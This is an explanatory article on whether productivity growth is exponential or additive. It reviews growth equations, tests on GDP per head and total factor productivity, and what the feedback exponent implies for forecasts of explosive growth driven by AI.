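# Does productivity growth slow as productivity rises, and would that limit growth driven by AI?

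## The claim and the equation behind it

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of work and equipment. Economists usually describe its growth as exponential, meaning that it rises by a steady percentage each year. Some now argue that the record fits additive growth better, in which productivity rises by about the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage shrinks as the level rises. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart over a decade, but over a lifetime they give very different levels of productivity. The dispute also matters for forecasts of very rapid growth from artificial intelligence, because those forecasts depend on whether each technical advance makes the next one easier or harder.

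If US productivity is set to 1 in 1947, the additive claim is that it rises by 0.025 every year. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, and Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, fit this figure to the post-war record. Growth is 2.5% in the first year. It falls to 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity has reached 2, and to 1% after 60 years, when productivity has reached 2.5. If productivity instead grew by a steady 2.5% a year, it would reach about 2.7 after 40 years and 4.4 after 60, when the yearly gain would be 0.11, more than four times the initial gain.

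Jones and colleagues argue that economists should not have expected productivity to grow at a constant percentage rate. In their view, the slowdown in the American figures is a puzzle only for people who expect that.

### What the words measure

Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In 2024 it rose by 1.3% across the OECD's member countries, which are mostly rich, and by 2.2% in the United States. US productivity growth averaged about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995–2004, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026). Where nobody recorded hours, as for much of the nineteenth century, historians use GDP per head, a rougher measure because it also rises when people work longer hours or more of them have jobs.

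Labour productivity can rise simply because workers get more machines. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to remove that effect. The usual calculation starts from

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is hours worked, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third. A is TFP, the part of output that measured capital and labour leave unexplained. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1.5%. Capital accounts for one third of 3%, or 1 point, and labour for two thirds of 1.5%, another point. TFP therefore grew by 1%, while labour productivity grew by 1.5%.

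Economists use A to measure technology, but because it is a residual, it also captures other things, such as how intensively firms use the equipment they already own. Labour productivity and TFP can grow at very different rates over short periods. In the four quarters to early 2026, US labour productivity rose by roughly 2.5%, but TFP rose by only 0.07% after the San Francisco Federal Reserve adjusted it for how intensively firms ran their equipment. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Luck) uses this contrast to question whether the boom is real. The additive claim is about TFP over decades, so one year's figure has almost no bearing on it.

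The level is productivity at a given time, such as 2 after 40 years in the example above. The increment is the absolute change in a year, here 0.025. The growth rate is the increment divided by the level, here 1.25%. So if the increment stays constant while the level rises, the growth rate must fall.

When TFP rises by constant increments, labour productivity tends to rise by increasing ones, because better technology makes more equipment worth buying and so raises capital per hour. In the standard model that Jones and colleagues use, labour productivity is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP. This is A^1.5 when α is one third, so if TFP doubles, labour productivity rises to about 2.8 times its starting level. With constant TFP increments, the growth rate of labour productivity still falls over that doubling, from 3.75% to about 1.9%. An upward curve in labour productivity or GDP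 per head is therefore not, by itself, evidence against additive TFP.

### One equation for every case

A single equation covers exponential growth, additive growth and the cases around them:

dA/dt = c · A^φ

The left side is the increment, the amount of new technology per year. The constant c sets the scale and stands for everything other than the level of technology, including research effort (the people, machines and money that go into new technology). The feedback exponent φ expresses how the increment responds to the level already reached. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

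growth rate = c · A^(φ−1)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(φ−1). Many economists write β for 1 − φ, so the growth rate becomes c · A^(−β), and a larger β means growth falls faster as A rises. Every case in the table starts at A = 1 with growth of 2.5%, so c is 0.025.

| φ | What happens to the increment as A rises | Growth at A = 1 | Growth at A = 2 | Growth at A = 4 | Years for A to go from 1 to 4 |
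|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | rises faster than A | 2.50% | 3.54% | 5.00% | 40 |
| 1 | rises in proportion to A | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.50% | 55 |
| 0.5 | rises more slowly than A | 2.50% | 1.77% | 1.25% | 80 |
| 0 | stays constant | 2.50% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 120 |
| −1 | shrinks | 2.50% | 0.63% | 0.16% | 300 |
| −2 | shrinks quickly | 2.50% | 0.31% | 0.04% | 840 |

Growth is exponential when φ = 1 and additive when φ = 0. When φ is below 0, even the absolute gains shrink. Productivity keeps rising in all these cases, but at φ = −2 the second doubling takes about 750 years, which most people would consider stagnation.

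Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the exponent an economic meaning. If φ is above zero, past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, and if it is below zero, they make them less productive because the easiest ideas have already been found. If φ is zero, a unit of research effort yields the same number of new ideas whatever people already know. In Philippon's account, growth is exponential if the supply of possible new ideas is proportional to the stock of existing ones. It is additive if the supply does not depend on the stock, for example if ideas occur to people at a steady rate per person. He finds the proportional version implausible, and there is no obvious reason why doubling the number of existing products should exactly double the number of ideas for new ones.

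The same feedback can be positive when growth is measured in increments and negative when it is measured in percentages. At φ = 0.5, for example, earlier discoveries help researchers and the increments grow, but the growth rate falls because the increments grow more slowly than the level. The claim concerns percentage growth, so any φ below 1 counts as a negative feedback.

Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, treats this as a serious weakness of many growth models, because a slight change in the crucial exponent makes long-run growth either fade to zero or rise without limit. The problem is milder over a human lifetime. If φ is 0.95, a doubling of technology lowers growth from 2.5% to 2.4%, and all historical series are too noisy to detect that change. Over such periods, how far φ is from 1 matters much more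 than whether it equals 1.

When φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. At φ = 1.5, A becomes infinite after exactly 80 years, which is called a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

### A pattern over time and a causal feedback

The claim that productivity growth slows as productivity rises can mean two things. It may describe a pattern in which growth was lower in years when the level was higher, which anyone with a long enough productivity series can check. Or it may be a causal claim that, for a given amount of research effort, a higher level of technology makes growth slower. Only the causal claim describes a feedback. Testing it properly would require an experiment that nobody can run on an economy. Charles Jones, who proposes this experiment for all equations of this kind, would hold everyone's decisions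 fixed, double the existing stock, and see whether the yearly change doubles too.

The pattern can easily arise without the feedback. If φ is exactly 1, so that the level of technology has no effect on the growth rate, and some other source of growth runs out, the series will show high growth at low levels and low growth at high levels, even though the level caused none of it. Schooling is one candidate. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that rising education supplied about half a percentage point of the 2% a year by which US GDP per person has grown since the 1950s. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century and has since levelled off. Once it stops rising, that half point disappears, whatever the level of technology. A TFP series that counts hours without adjusting for education will include part of this effect.

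Growth may also be slowing because inventions now add less to output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms get more patents per unit of research spending than they used to, but that firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, has declined. Patents vary enormously in value, so this is far from proving that good ideas are as easy to find as ever. But it suggests that a slowdown in output may not mean a slowdown in discovery.

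The opposite error is also possible, because the feedback can be strong even when the pattern is mild. If research effort grows while each advance becomes harder, the two effects can roughly cancel. This is why economists studying much the same American history estimate very different exponents. Philippon concludes that φ = 0, and Jones and colleagues that it is close to zero, both from the path of TFP alone. Charles Jones allows for the large rise in the number of researchers and estimates a β of about 3, which puts φ near −2. Zero is the correct causal value of φ only if effective research effort stayed roughly constant over the period. If effort rose, the true φ is lower and the feedback is stronger than the pattern suggests.

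Philippon argues that the research data are poor, because formal spending on research and development captures only a fraction of what goes into innovation, and that estimates of φ based on it are unstable. That is a fair reason to distrust the estimate of −2, but it does not support zero as a causal estimate, because poor measurement of research effort is not evidence that the effort stayed constant. Jones and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity, since that puzzle concerns how research turns into ideas rather than the path of TFP. Their evidence therefore supports additive growth as a description of TFP's path.

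### Explosive growth and the forecasts about AI

The pattern may be all a forecaster needs to predict the next decade under familiar conditions. It is a poor guide to what would happen if research effort changed drastically, as many forecasts about AI assume it will.

Some of those forecasts include explosive growth, which can mean either that the percentage growth rate keeps rising, as it does in the equation whenever φ is above 1, or that growth passes a threshold. Davidson sets the threshold at 30% a year for world output, about ten times the current rate. Output would then double in under three years, compared with more than twenty today. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require output to exceed 130% of its highest previous value, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify.

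Growth can fit one meaning without fitting another. On the path with φ = 1.5, growth accelerates from the start but does not reach 30% until year 73, seven years before the singularity. An economy growing at a constant 35% would exceed the threshold without accelerating.

Davidson's case for taking the possibility seriously rests on a feedback loop. Through most of history, he argues, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could do research in place of people might restore it, because an economy can spend extra output on more AI. In the equation, c would then rise as technology advanced, while the factor A^(−β) lowered the growth rate.

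If β were zero, a fixed amount of research effort would sustain growth indefinitely, and a growing amount would speed it up. If β is positive, research effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. We assume for simplicity that doubling research effort doubles the flow of new technology. Each 1% advance in technology then requires 1% more research effort if φ is 0, and 3% more if φ is −2.

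Charles Jones works out what this means for automation in a simple model where machines take over a growing share of research tasks but people still make the goods. Growth explodes once the automated share reaches β. With β at two thirds, machines need to take over two thirds of the tasks. With β above 1 no share is large enough, and an explosion would require machines to take over the production of goods as well. (Erdil and Besiroglu use the letter φ for what Jones calls β, so their figures do not fit his equation without translation.)

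## Tests on GDP per head since 1870

Several researchers reported constant increments in GDP per head years before Philippon looked for them in TFP. GDP per head was an obvious measure to test because historians have estimated it back to 1870 for many countries, but it is only indirect evidence about technology.

### Kitov's constant increment

Kitov (2008), in *Real GDP per capita in developed countries*, starts from a one-line model:

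growth rate of GDP per head = b / G

G is GDP per head and b is a fixed number of dollars. (Kitov writes A for b, but A usually stands for TFP.) This is the additive case, φ = 0, applied to GDP per head. Kitov estimates b at around $450 in 2002 prices for large successful economies, so growth would be 3% at a GDP per head of $15,000 and 1% at $45,000.

Kitov plots each year's increment in GDP per head against its level and fits a straight line. If increments are constant, the slope is zero. If GDP per head grows by a steady 2% a year, the slope is 0.02, because each extra dollar adds two cents to the next increment. A good test has to distinguish a slope of 0 from one of 0.02, which is a small difference when recessions and booms move the yearly increments by hundreds of dollars.

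The first results, for 19 OECD countries from 1950 to 2003, were mixed. France, Italy and Japan had slightly negative slopes, and Austria's was almost zero. But the slope was 0.022 in both the UK and Australia and 0.017 in the United States, about what exponential growth would produce. Canada's was 0.009. Ireland's was 0.061, so even its percentage growth was rising. Kitov set aside Ireland and Norway as too small to matter to the world economy, and Greece, Portugal and New Zealand as underperformers. The remaining agreement is less impressive because he dropped these countries after seeing their results.

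*Real GDP per capita since 1870* (Kitov and Kitov, 2012) extended the series to 2011 and back to 1870 for thirteen countries. The recession after 2008 pulled the post-war slopes down, to 0.007 in the UK and 0.006 in the United States and Canada. Only Australia's, at 0.016, still differed significantly from zero. These results don't establish the Kitovs' conclusion that increments are constant, because a test that fails to rule out zero also fails to rule out every other value within its margin of error. The American slope has a standard error of 0.008, so its plausible range is about −0.010 to 0.022, which includes both zero (constant increments) and 0.02 (steady 2% growth). The same is true of Canada, Sweden and the UK, while Australia's range includes 0.02 but not zero. The evidence against steady 2% growth is much stronger for France, Italy, Japan and Spain, where the slope is at least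 three standard errors below 0.02.

The data from before 1940 are weaker still. Here the Kitovs also regress increments on time. American increments averaged $65 a year in 1990 prices. Under exponential growth of 1.5% a year, they would have risen by about $1 each year. The estimated rise is $0.55 with a standard error of $1.69, which is too imprecise to distinguish a rise of $1 from no rise. When the Kitovs regress increments on the level of GDP per head instead, all thirteen slopes are positive, from 0.017 to 0.071, and those for Japan, Sweden and the UK are significant at the 5% level. That looks more like exponential growth, or even acceleration, than a constant increment.

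A later update is more favourable to the claim, at least for the United States. Kitov and Kitov (2021), in *Real GDP per capita*, used data to 2018 and found that American GDP per head rose by an average of $643 a year from 1961, in 2011 prices, and that this annual increase trended upward by only $1 a year. With exponential growth at the country's average rate of just under 2%, the increase would have trended upward by about $12 a year. If each year's deviation is independent of the last, the yearly variation implies a standard error of roughly $5 for the trend, so the longer series counts against steady exponential growth.

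American increments after 2000 averaged 75% of their earlier size in the Maddison Project's figures and 99% in the Conference Board's. Steady exponential growth would have produced about 170%, so both results are closer to the 100% implied by additive growth. Elsewhere the increments have been far from constant. After 2000 they fell by almost half in France and by more than four fifths in Italy, but rose by about a third in Germany and by half in Switzerland.

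Kitov's full equation has a second term, equal to half the growth rate of the number of people of one age. The age is nine in the United States and eighteen in Japan, where the factor is two thirds instead of a half. The Kitovs attribute about 20% of the growth in American GDP per head since 1960 to this term, and Kitov uses it to explain why the American trend was positive in the early data. This claim is much weaker than the claim that increments are constant, which could be true even if this term is worthless. The Kitovs looked for the equation that fitted best and did not start from a theory of how nine-year-olds affect output. With dozens of ages to choose from in each country, some will match the ups and downs of growth by chance.

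### The break between 1940 and 1950

Even in the Kitovs' account, GDP per head follows two straight lines, with a large break between them. In the United States, the average annual increase rose from $65 before 1940 to $350 after 1950, both in 1990 prices. It grew 4.4-fold in Switzerland and 19-fold in Spain. Extending the pre-1940 American line by 60 years would have predicted a total rise of about $3,900, but after 1950 GDP per head rose by that much about every eleven years.

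The Kitovs suspect that the break comes from measurement, since statisticians began to compile GDP systematically only around that time and the earlier figures are reconstructions. This is hard to believe as a full explanation, because a new definition that multiplied the increments by five would normally multiply the level by about five too, and American GDP per head did not jump fivefold in the 1940s. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, describe a real acceleration. In most of the countries they studied, a long period of fairly steady growth ended in a sudden fall in GDP. GDP then grew at roughly double its old percentage rate for decades. The faster growth continued after GDP had passed its original path, so it was more than recovery.

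In *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, Papell and Prodan (2014) tested more than 139 years of GDP per head and found evidence of constant percentage growth, which they call a "linear trend", in the United States and Canada. Three other OECD countries had lasting shifts in the level of GDP per head but not in its growth rate, while the growth rate changed in seven OECD and four Asian countries. The Kitovs did not test a single exponential curve over the whole period, partly because they considered two straight lines simpler. For the United States, however, one exponential curve is simpler, because it needs no break and has fewer parameters than two lines.

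Since 1960, a constant increment has been the better description of American GDP per head, but over the whole period since 1870 it fails badly unless the increment is allowed to jump. The same problem is larger for economic growth before 1870.

### Comparing straight lines with exponential curves

In *Is Post-War Economic Growth Exponential?*, Wibe and Carlén (2006) tested whether growth in 25 OECD countries after the Second World War was linear or exponential. They used the Box-Cox method, which looks for the power that turns a curve into a straight line. A power of 1 means that GDP per head itself follows a straight line, while a power of 0, which by convention stands for the logarithm, means that growth is exponential. They found growth to be roughly linear and "definitely not exponential".

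*Reviewing Long Run Trends in Productivity* (2015), by the British consultancy SQW, makes a simpler comparison using GDP per hour worked, which measures productivity better than GDP per head does. It covers 36 advanced economies over 1950–2014, or as much of that period as the data allow. A straight line fitted better than an exponential curve in 28 of them. The United States was among the eight exceptions, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.986 for the exponential and 0.983 for the line.

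Such small differences mean little. A straight line fitted to a perfect exponential curve growing at 2% a year for fifty years has an R² of about 0.98, so a good fit over that period can't distinguish the two shapes. The years are also not independent observations, because each year's GDP starts from where the previous year's ended, and one deep recession can shift every later point.

Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, dealt with the second problem by modelling the increments instead of the levels. They studied 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013, using the equation

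increment in year t = b · (1 + r)^t + error

Here r is the growth rate of the increments. It is zero if growth is linear and equals the growth rate of GDP per head if growth is exponential. For each country they tried 50 values of r between 0 and 6%. At each value they fitted an ARIMA model, a type of time-series model that lets one year's error carry over into the next. They chose the value with the best score on the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

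They also repeated the analysis without the financial crisis, and again without the 1960s, when Europe was still catching up with the United States. The table gives the best-fitting r for each period.

| | 1960–2013 | 1960–2007 | 1970–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0.74% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.25% | 3.18% | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | 0 | 2.82% | 0 |
| Australia | 1.10% | 2.45% | 1.72% |
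| Countries with r = 0, out of 18 | 11 | 4 | 13 |

Linear growth fits best in 11 countries over the full period, but in only 4 when the data stop in 2007. Dropping the last six years changes the British result from almost linear growth to increments that rise by more than 3% a year. It is not clear which period is better to use. Growth in many of these countries stayed weak after the crisis, so leaving those years out discards evidence of a slowdown, but including them gives a lot of weight to one financial shock at the end of the sample. Italy's result is unstable even within the full period, since the best value of r is 0 by one criterion and 6%, the highest value tried, by another.

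The American figure for 1960–2007 fits neither hypothesis. GDP per head grew by somewhat more than 2% a year over that period, so the increments grew about a third as fast as the level. That corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.3 for GDP per head.

In the published version, Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2018) count eleven countries with rather linear growth, five with exponential growth below the 2–3% that policy institutions treat as normal, and two with exponential growth above it. They had warned in 2016 that the results depend heavily on the sample period and that other curves might fit some countries better. Their evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that growth is exponential everywhere, but it does not establish that GDP per head always rises by a constant amount each year.

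Forecasting is a harder test than fitting past data. SQW used the twenty years of data up to 1994 to forecast British output per hour in 2014. On an index where 2011 is 100, the exponential forecast was 124.5, the linear forecast was 105.5, and the actual figure was 98.7. The linear forecast was much closer, though still too high. However, the test covers only one country and ends in the weak years after the 2008 financial crisis.

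### What else can bend GDP per head

One cause of slowing growth in GDP per head is the end of catch-up. Lange and colleagues describe how European firms after the war adopted production methods that American firms already used. Growth was fast while there was much to copy and slowed as the gap closed. On a graph, this looks the same as the additive pattern. But catch-up cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear model did at least as well when Lange and colleagues used only data from 1970 onward.

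A low GDP per head does not by itself bring fast growth either. Kitov found that increments in India and the Soviet Union were far below the French average, and that China's had only just reached the pace of the leading countries by 2003. The value of b differs between countries, and the equation does not explain why.

Growth in GDP per head can also slow when productivity growth doesn't, because it depends on hours worked per inhabitant as well. Suppose output per hour grows by a steady 2% a year. If hours per inhabitant rise by 0.5% a year as more women take jobs, GDP per head grows by about 2.5% a year. If hours per inhabitant later fall by 0.5% a year as the population ages, that growth drops to about 1.5%.

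Japan is the best-known case. Its GDP per head has grown slowly, but in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao calculate that its GDP per working-age adult rose by 31.9% between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the American 29.5%. They also find that many rich countries follow similar balanced growth paths by this measure, which in the standard model means growth at a constant percentage rate. Ageing therefore explains much of why Japan seemed to fall behind, but less of the slowdown it shares with America, since both figures amount to only about 1.3% a year. SQW's straight lines are for output per hour, which neither ageing nor shorter hours reduces directly.

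More recent work also points to slower growth in rich countries but doesn't settle the cause. Burgess, Langendorf and Moyer (2023), in *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence*, find that growth in GDP per head first rises and then declines as regions become richer. The decline resembles what Kitov's equation predicts, but the initial rise contradicts it, because b/G is highest where people are poorest. In a survey of long-term projections, Liu and McKibbin (2025) report general agreement that growth in world GDP per head will keep slowing. The reasons they list are ageing, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. Of these, only slower technological progress could be the feedback from technology to its own growth.

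Jones and colleagues tested total factor productivity (TFP) to isolate technology. Their result isn't directly comparable with those above, because output per hour curves upward when TFP rises in a straight line.

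## Tests on total factor productivity

Philippon compares additive and exponential growth by how well each forecasts TFP many years ahead. His two models are

additive: A(t+h) = A(t) + b · h

exponential: A(t+h) = A(t) · e^(g·h)

where h is the number of years ahead, b is the increment and g is the growth rate. If both models start from the same level with 2% growth, the exponential forecast pulls ahead by roughly (g·h)²/2, which is 2% after ten years. Philippon supposes that measured TFP typically strays from its true path by 1%, so it takes about ten years for the gap to reach twice the noise. After one year the gap is only 0.02%, far too small to see.

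### Forecasting post-war America

In the simplest test, Philippon fits both models to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extends them to 2019. Both fit the first period about equally well. After 1983, TFP stays close to the linear projection and falls far below the exponential one, but this result depends on one choice of date.

His main test uses every possible starting date. Each year, both models update their estimate of the trend:

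new estimate = (1 − ζ) · old estimate + ζ · latest observation

The latest observation is the year's increment in the additive model and the year's percentage growth in the exponential one. The estimate responds to new data about as much as a 20-year moving average when ζ is 0.05, and a 10-year average when ζ is 0.1. Philippon then extends the trend by 10 or 20 years and compares the forecast with actual TFP. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error as a share of the average TFP level in the period.

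| Period and ζ | 10 years, additive | 10 years, exponential | 20 years, additive | 20 years, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–2019, 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.112 |
| 1947–2019, 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.120 |
| 1890–2019, 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.209 |
| 1890–2019, 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.237 |

The additive model forecasts better in every comparison, and its advantage is larger at the longer horizon. To find out how often this would happen by chance, Philippon simulated 5,000 economies with exponential growth. Each had 73 years of growth with the American average of 1.36% and the American year-to-year variation of 1.22 percentage points. The exponential model usually forecast these economies better, but the additive model did better in about a quarter of them. Its advantage exceeded 1.5 percentage points, roughly the gap in the real data, in 98 economies,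 or about 2%. All 98 were among the 2,495 that happened to grow more slowly in their second half, so an exponential economy that slows down has about a 4% chance of producing such a gap.

That is decent evidence against steady exponential growth, but it is weaker than it looks. The observed ten-year gap is 1.6 points when ζ is 0.05 but only 1.35 when ζ is 0.1. In the same simulations, a gap of 1.35 points arises in 2% to 5% of exponential economies and in up to about 10% of economies with a slowdown.

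The simulated economies also have a constant underlying growth rate. An exponentially growing economy whose growth rate dropped once, for reasons unrelated to its technology, would produce a large gap much more often. Philippon replies that a model free to slow down at any time would include the additive model as a special case, so testing against it would be meaningless. He also reports that when he lets both trends break at particular dates, the additive model needs fewer breaks and still forecasts better.

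### The Bayesian comparison since 1890

Jones and colleagues built a more elaborate test on the same source, a historical data set by the economists Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat. They used American TFP from 1890 to 2022 and left out 1942–46, when the war distorted output. They set TFP to 1 in 1890. It was already close to 3 by 1947, so the post-war increment is about 0.07 on this scale instead of 0.025.

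Both models now have a trend that can drift:

additive: A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + noise

exponential: A(t) = A(t−1) · (1 + g(t)) · e^noise

Each year's trend, b(t) or g(t), equals the previous year's plus a small random shock. The exponential model is therefore more flexible than the textbook version, because its growth rate can fall over time. A Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a trend from noise, estimates each year's trend using only data up to that year. The additive trend has one large shift in 130 years, from around 0.02 until the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, and then fluctuates around that value. The exponential trend is about 1.5% until the 1930s, rises to about 2%, and begins a long decline in the 1970s.

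From each year, both models produce a range of possible values for TFP ten years later, with a probability density for each value. A model scores well if it gave a high density to the value that TFP actually reached. Jones and colleagues take the logarithm of that density and add up the results over the years. If D is the additive model's total minus the exponential model's, the weight on the additive model is

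w = 0.1 · e^(γD) / (0.1 · e^(γD) + 0.9)

The 0.1 and 0.9 are the starting weights, which strongly favour the exponential model. The factor γ damps the response to new evidence. Ordinary Bayesian updating sets it to 1, which assumes that one of the two models is exactly right and that the noise follows a normal distribution. Jones and colleagues believe neither, and they note that noisy data can easily produce a D of 3. That would raise the additive weight from 0.1 to 0.69 if γ were 1, but raises it only to 0.19 at their chosen value of 0.25. At that value, D has to be about 27 for the additive weight to reach 0.99.

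The weight stays near 0.1 until about the 1970s, then climbs. It has been close to 1 since about 1980, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The earlier data could not show which model was better, because growth before the First World War was too slow to show much curvature and neither model predicted the acceleration of the 1930s. Robert Solow, whose 1957 study founded this way of measuring TFP, thought TFP grew at a roughly constant rate. He had data only for 1909–49, and when Jones and colleagues restrict their test to those years, the weights barely move from their starting values.

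The final weight overstates how conclusive the evidence is. The ten-year forecasts that end in 2000 and in 2001 share nine years, so one surprise affects up to ten scores. Setting γ to 0.1 would roughly allow for this, and a D of 27 would then give a weight of 0.62, or 0.94 from even starting odds. Philippon's earlier Bayesian test dealt with the problem directly by calculating how the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated, and the additive model still ended with a weight near 1 at every horizon except the one-year horizon.

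The additive model also adjusts its trend to new data faster than the exponential model does. In the estimates of Jones and colleagues, the yearly noise is about 14 times the size of the trend shocks in the additive model and roughly 30 times in the exponential one. An increment 0.1 above the additive trend raises that trend by about 0.007, while a growth rate one percentage point above the exponential trend raises that trend by about 0.03 percentage points. The exponential forecasts therefore stay too high for longer after growth slows, which may exaggerate the additive model's advantage.

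This difference shows up in the forecast errors, which don't depend on the density scores. The mean squared error at ten years is 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the exponential one, so the typical additive error is about two thirds of the exponential error. The additive model's lead is smaller in Philippon's simpler test on data since 1890, where both models learn at the same speed and the typical additive error is about four fifths of the exponential error.

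Jones and colleagues also re-estimated the models each year using only data up to that year, let the trends return to a long-run average, and scored forecasts at 5 and 15 years. They then replaced the drifting trends with sudden breaks, and in one version gave the exponential model two breaks and the additive model only one. The additive weight ended near 1 each time, so it is unlikely that the result depends on one arbitrary setting. But all these checks use the same American history, in which growth was fast in the middle of the twentieth century and slower afterwards.

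### Other countries and professional forecasters

Philippon ran his forecast test on all 23 countries in the data set for 1950–2019, and the additive model had smaller ten-year errors in every one. Its average error was 0.102, compared with 0.162 for the exponential model. When Jones and colleagues applied their own models to data up to 2022, the additive model's error was typically 56% of the exponential model's. The ratio was lowest in New Zealand, at 26%, and was 81% in Japan.

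In the text of their February 2026 draft, Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the only country where the additive model does worse. But their table of errors gives a ratio of 0.577 for Ireland and 1.592 for Greece, which would make Greece the exception. The two figures are next to each other, so someone most likely swapped them. Ireland was already the outlier in Philippon's earlier Bayesian test, where both models fitted it poorly. Its GDP also differs a lot from its national income, which makes its TFP hard to interpret. Whichever country is the exception, the additive model does better in 22 of the 23 countries.

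Increments were not necessarily constant in those 22 countries. Philippon also measured average yearly increments before and after 1990, using American TFP in 1947 as the unit.

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |

In the euro area and Japan, the increments fell by more than half. The additive model forecasts these economies badly, but the exponential model, which predicts growing increments, does even worse. Some of the decline reflects the end of catch-up with the United States, but Philippon points out that the increments fell well below the American one, further than the end of catch-up would explain. He treats this as a real slowdown that the exponential model obscures, because every country has fallen short of that model's predictions.

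Catch-up also complicates the results for Asia. In the Penn World Table, an international data set, Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, almost linearly. If the rise had been exactly linear, annual growth would have fallen from about 6.5% to 1.3%. An exponential model fitted to the early decades would have far overestimated later TFP. Korean TFP is also close to linear, and the additive weight rises steadily in both countries. China's record is ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew strongly, with some acceleration between 2000 and 2010. These cases are good evidence that even "miracle" economies do not sustain exponential TFP growth for long. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because the end of catch-up would slow growth anyway.

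Jones and colleagues also examined ten-year forecasts of labour productivity from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made between 1992 and 2022, and official projections by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. They converted both into TFP and found that the additive model made them more probable, with a weight near 1 for the survey and slightly less for the Council, whose projections in 2017–21 were unusually optimistic. Where the survey and the additive model disagreed, the model was more accurate, especially between 2010 and 2020.

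This is weak evidence about whether forecasters believe in additive growth. At a starting rate of 1.2%, TFP would rise by 12% over ten years on the additive path and by 12.7% on the exponential one, so a ten-year forecast mainly reflects the growth rate the forecaster expects. Someone who believes in exponential growth but keeps lowering the rate after disappointments would make forecasts similar to the additive model's. The Council's reports for 1970 and 1971 projected exponential growth, with output per hour rising by 2.8% and 3% a year indefinitely.

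### Which productivity series

American TFP follows a straight line in some measures but not in others. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat's series covers the whole economy and counts every hour of work equally. John Fernald's series covers the business sector, corrects for how intensively firms use their equipment, and counts an hour by a better-educated worker as more labour. Philippon removed the education adjustment from Fernald's series and got a nearly straight line with increments of 0.0276, similar to the 0.0245 in the other series. With the adjustment, the increments shrink over time.

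Correcting TFP for education can have a large effect. Suppose uncorrected TFP follows the additive path, with growth falling from 2.5% to 1% over 60 years while the level rises 2.5-fold, and education raises the quality of labour by 0.5% a year. Since labour's share is two thirds, education accounts for a third of a percentage point of growth each year. The remaining growth falls from about 2.2% to 0.7% while the level roughly doubles, which corresponds to a φ of about −0.6 instead of 0. The corrected series therefore slows more sharply than the additive model predicts, and it is the better series if TFP is meant to measure technology.

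Moving from TFP to labour productivity has the opposite effect. Firms add equipment until the return on the last unit just covers its cost. If that cost is constant, then in the standard model (K/L)^(1−α) is proportional to A. Labour productivity, P, is A · (K/L)^α, which is why it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). When A rises by constant increments, it follows that

dP/dt = constant · P^α

So a φ of 0 for TFP corresponds to a φ for labour productivity equal to the capital share α, about one third. Each doubling of labour productivity then lowers its growth rate by 37%, compared with 50% for each doubling of TFP. For any φ below 1, β for labour productivity is (1 − α) times β for TFP.

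The additive model can also be tested on output per hour, which, unlike TFP, does not depend on estimates of the capital stock. Philippon forecast American output per hour for 1984–2019 from data up to 1983 and found that the additive model predicted the upward curve correctly, while the exponential model overshot. Errors in estimating the capital stock cannot explain this result. Lange and colleagues found that the increments in American GDP per head for 1960–2007 had a φ of roughly 0.3, which also matches the prediction of one third. That agreement may be a coincidence, since their estimate drops to zero when the sample runs to 2013.

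Because of the same relation, a value of φ estimated for one model can be wrong for another. Many growth models multiply labour by technology, as in Y = K^α · (M · L)^(1−α). In these models M equals A^(1/(1−α)), so M curves upward when A grows linearly. The same American data therefore give a φ of 0 for A and one third for M. A forecaster who uses Philippon's φ of 0 in a model based on M will predict too sharp a slowdown.

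### Noise, longer samples and gentler curves

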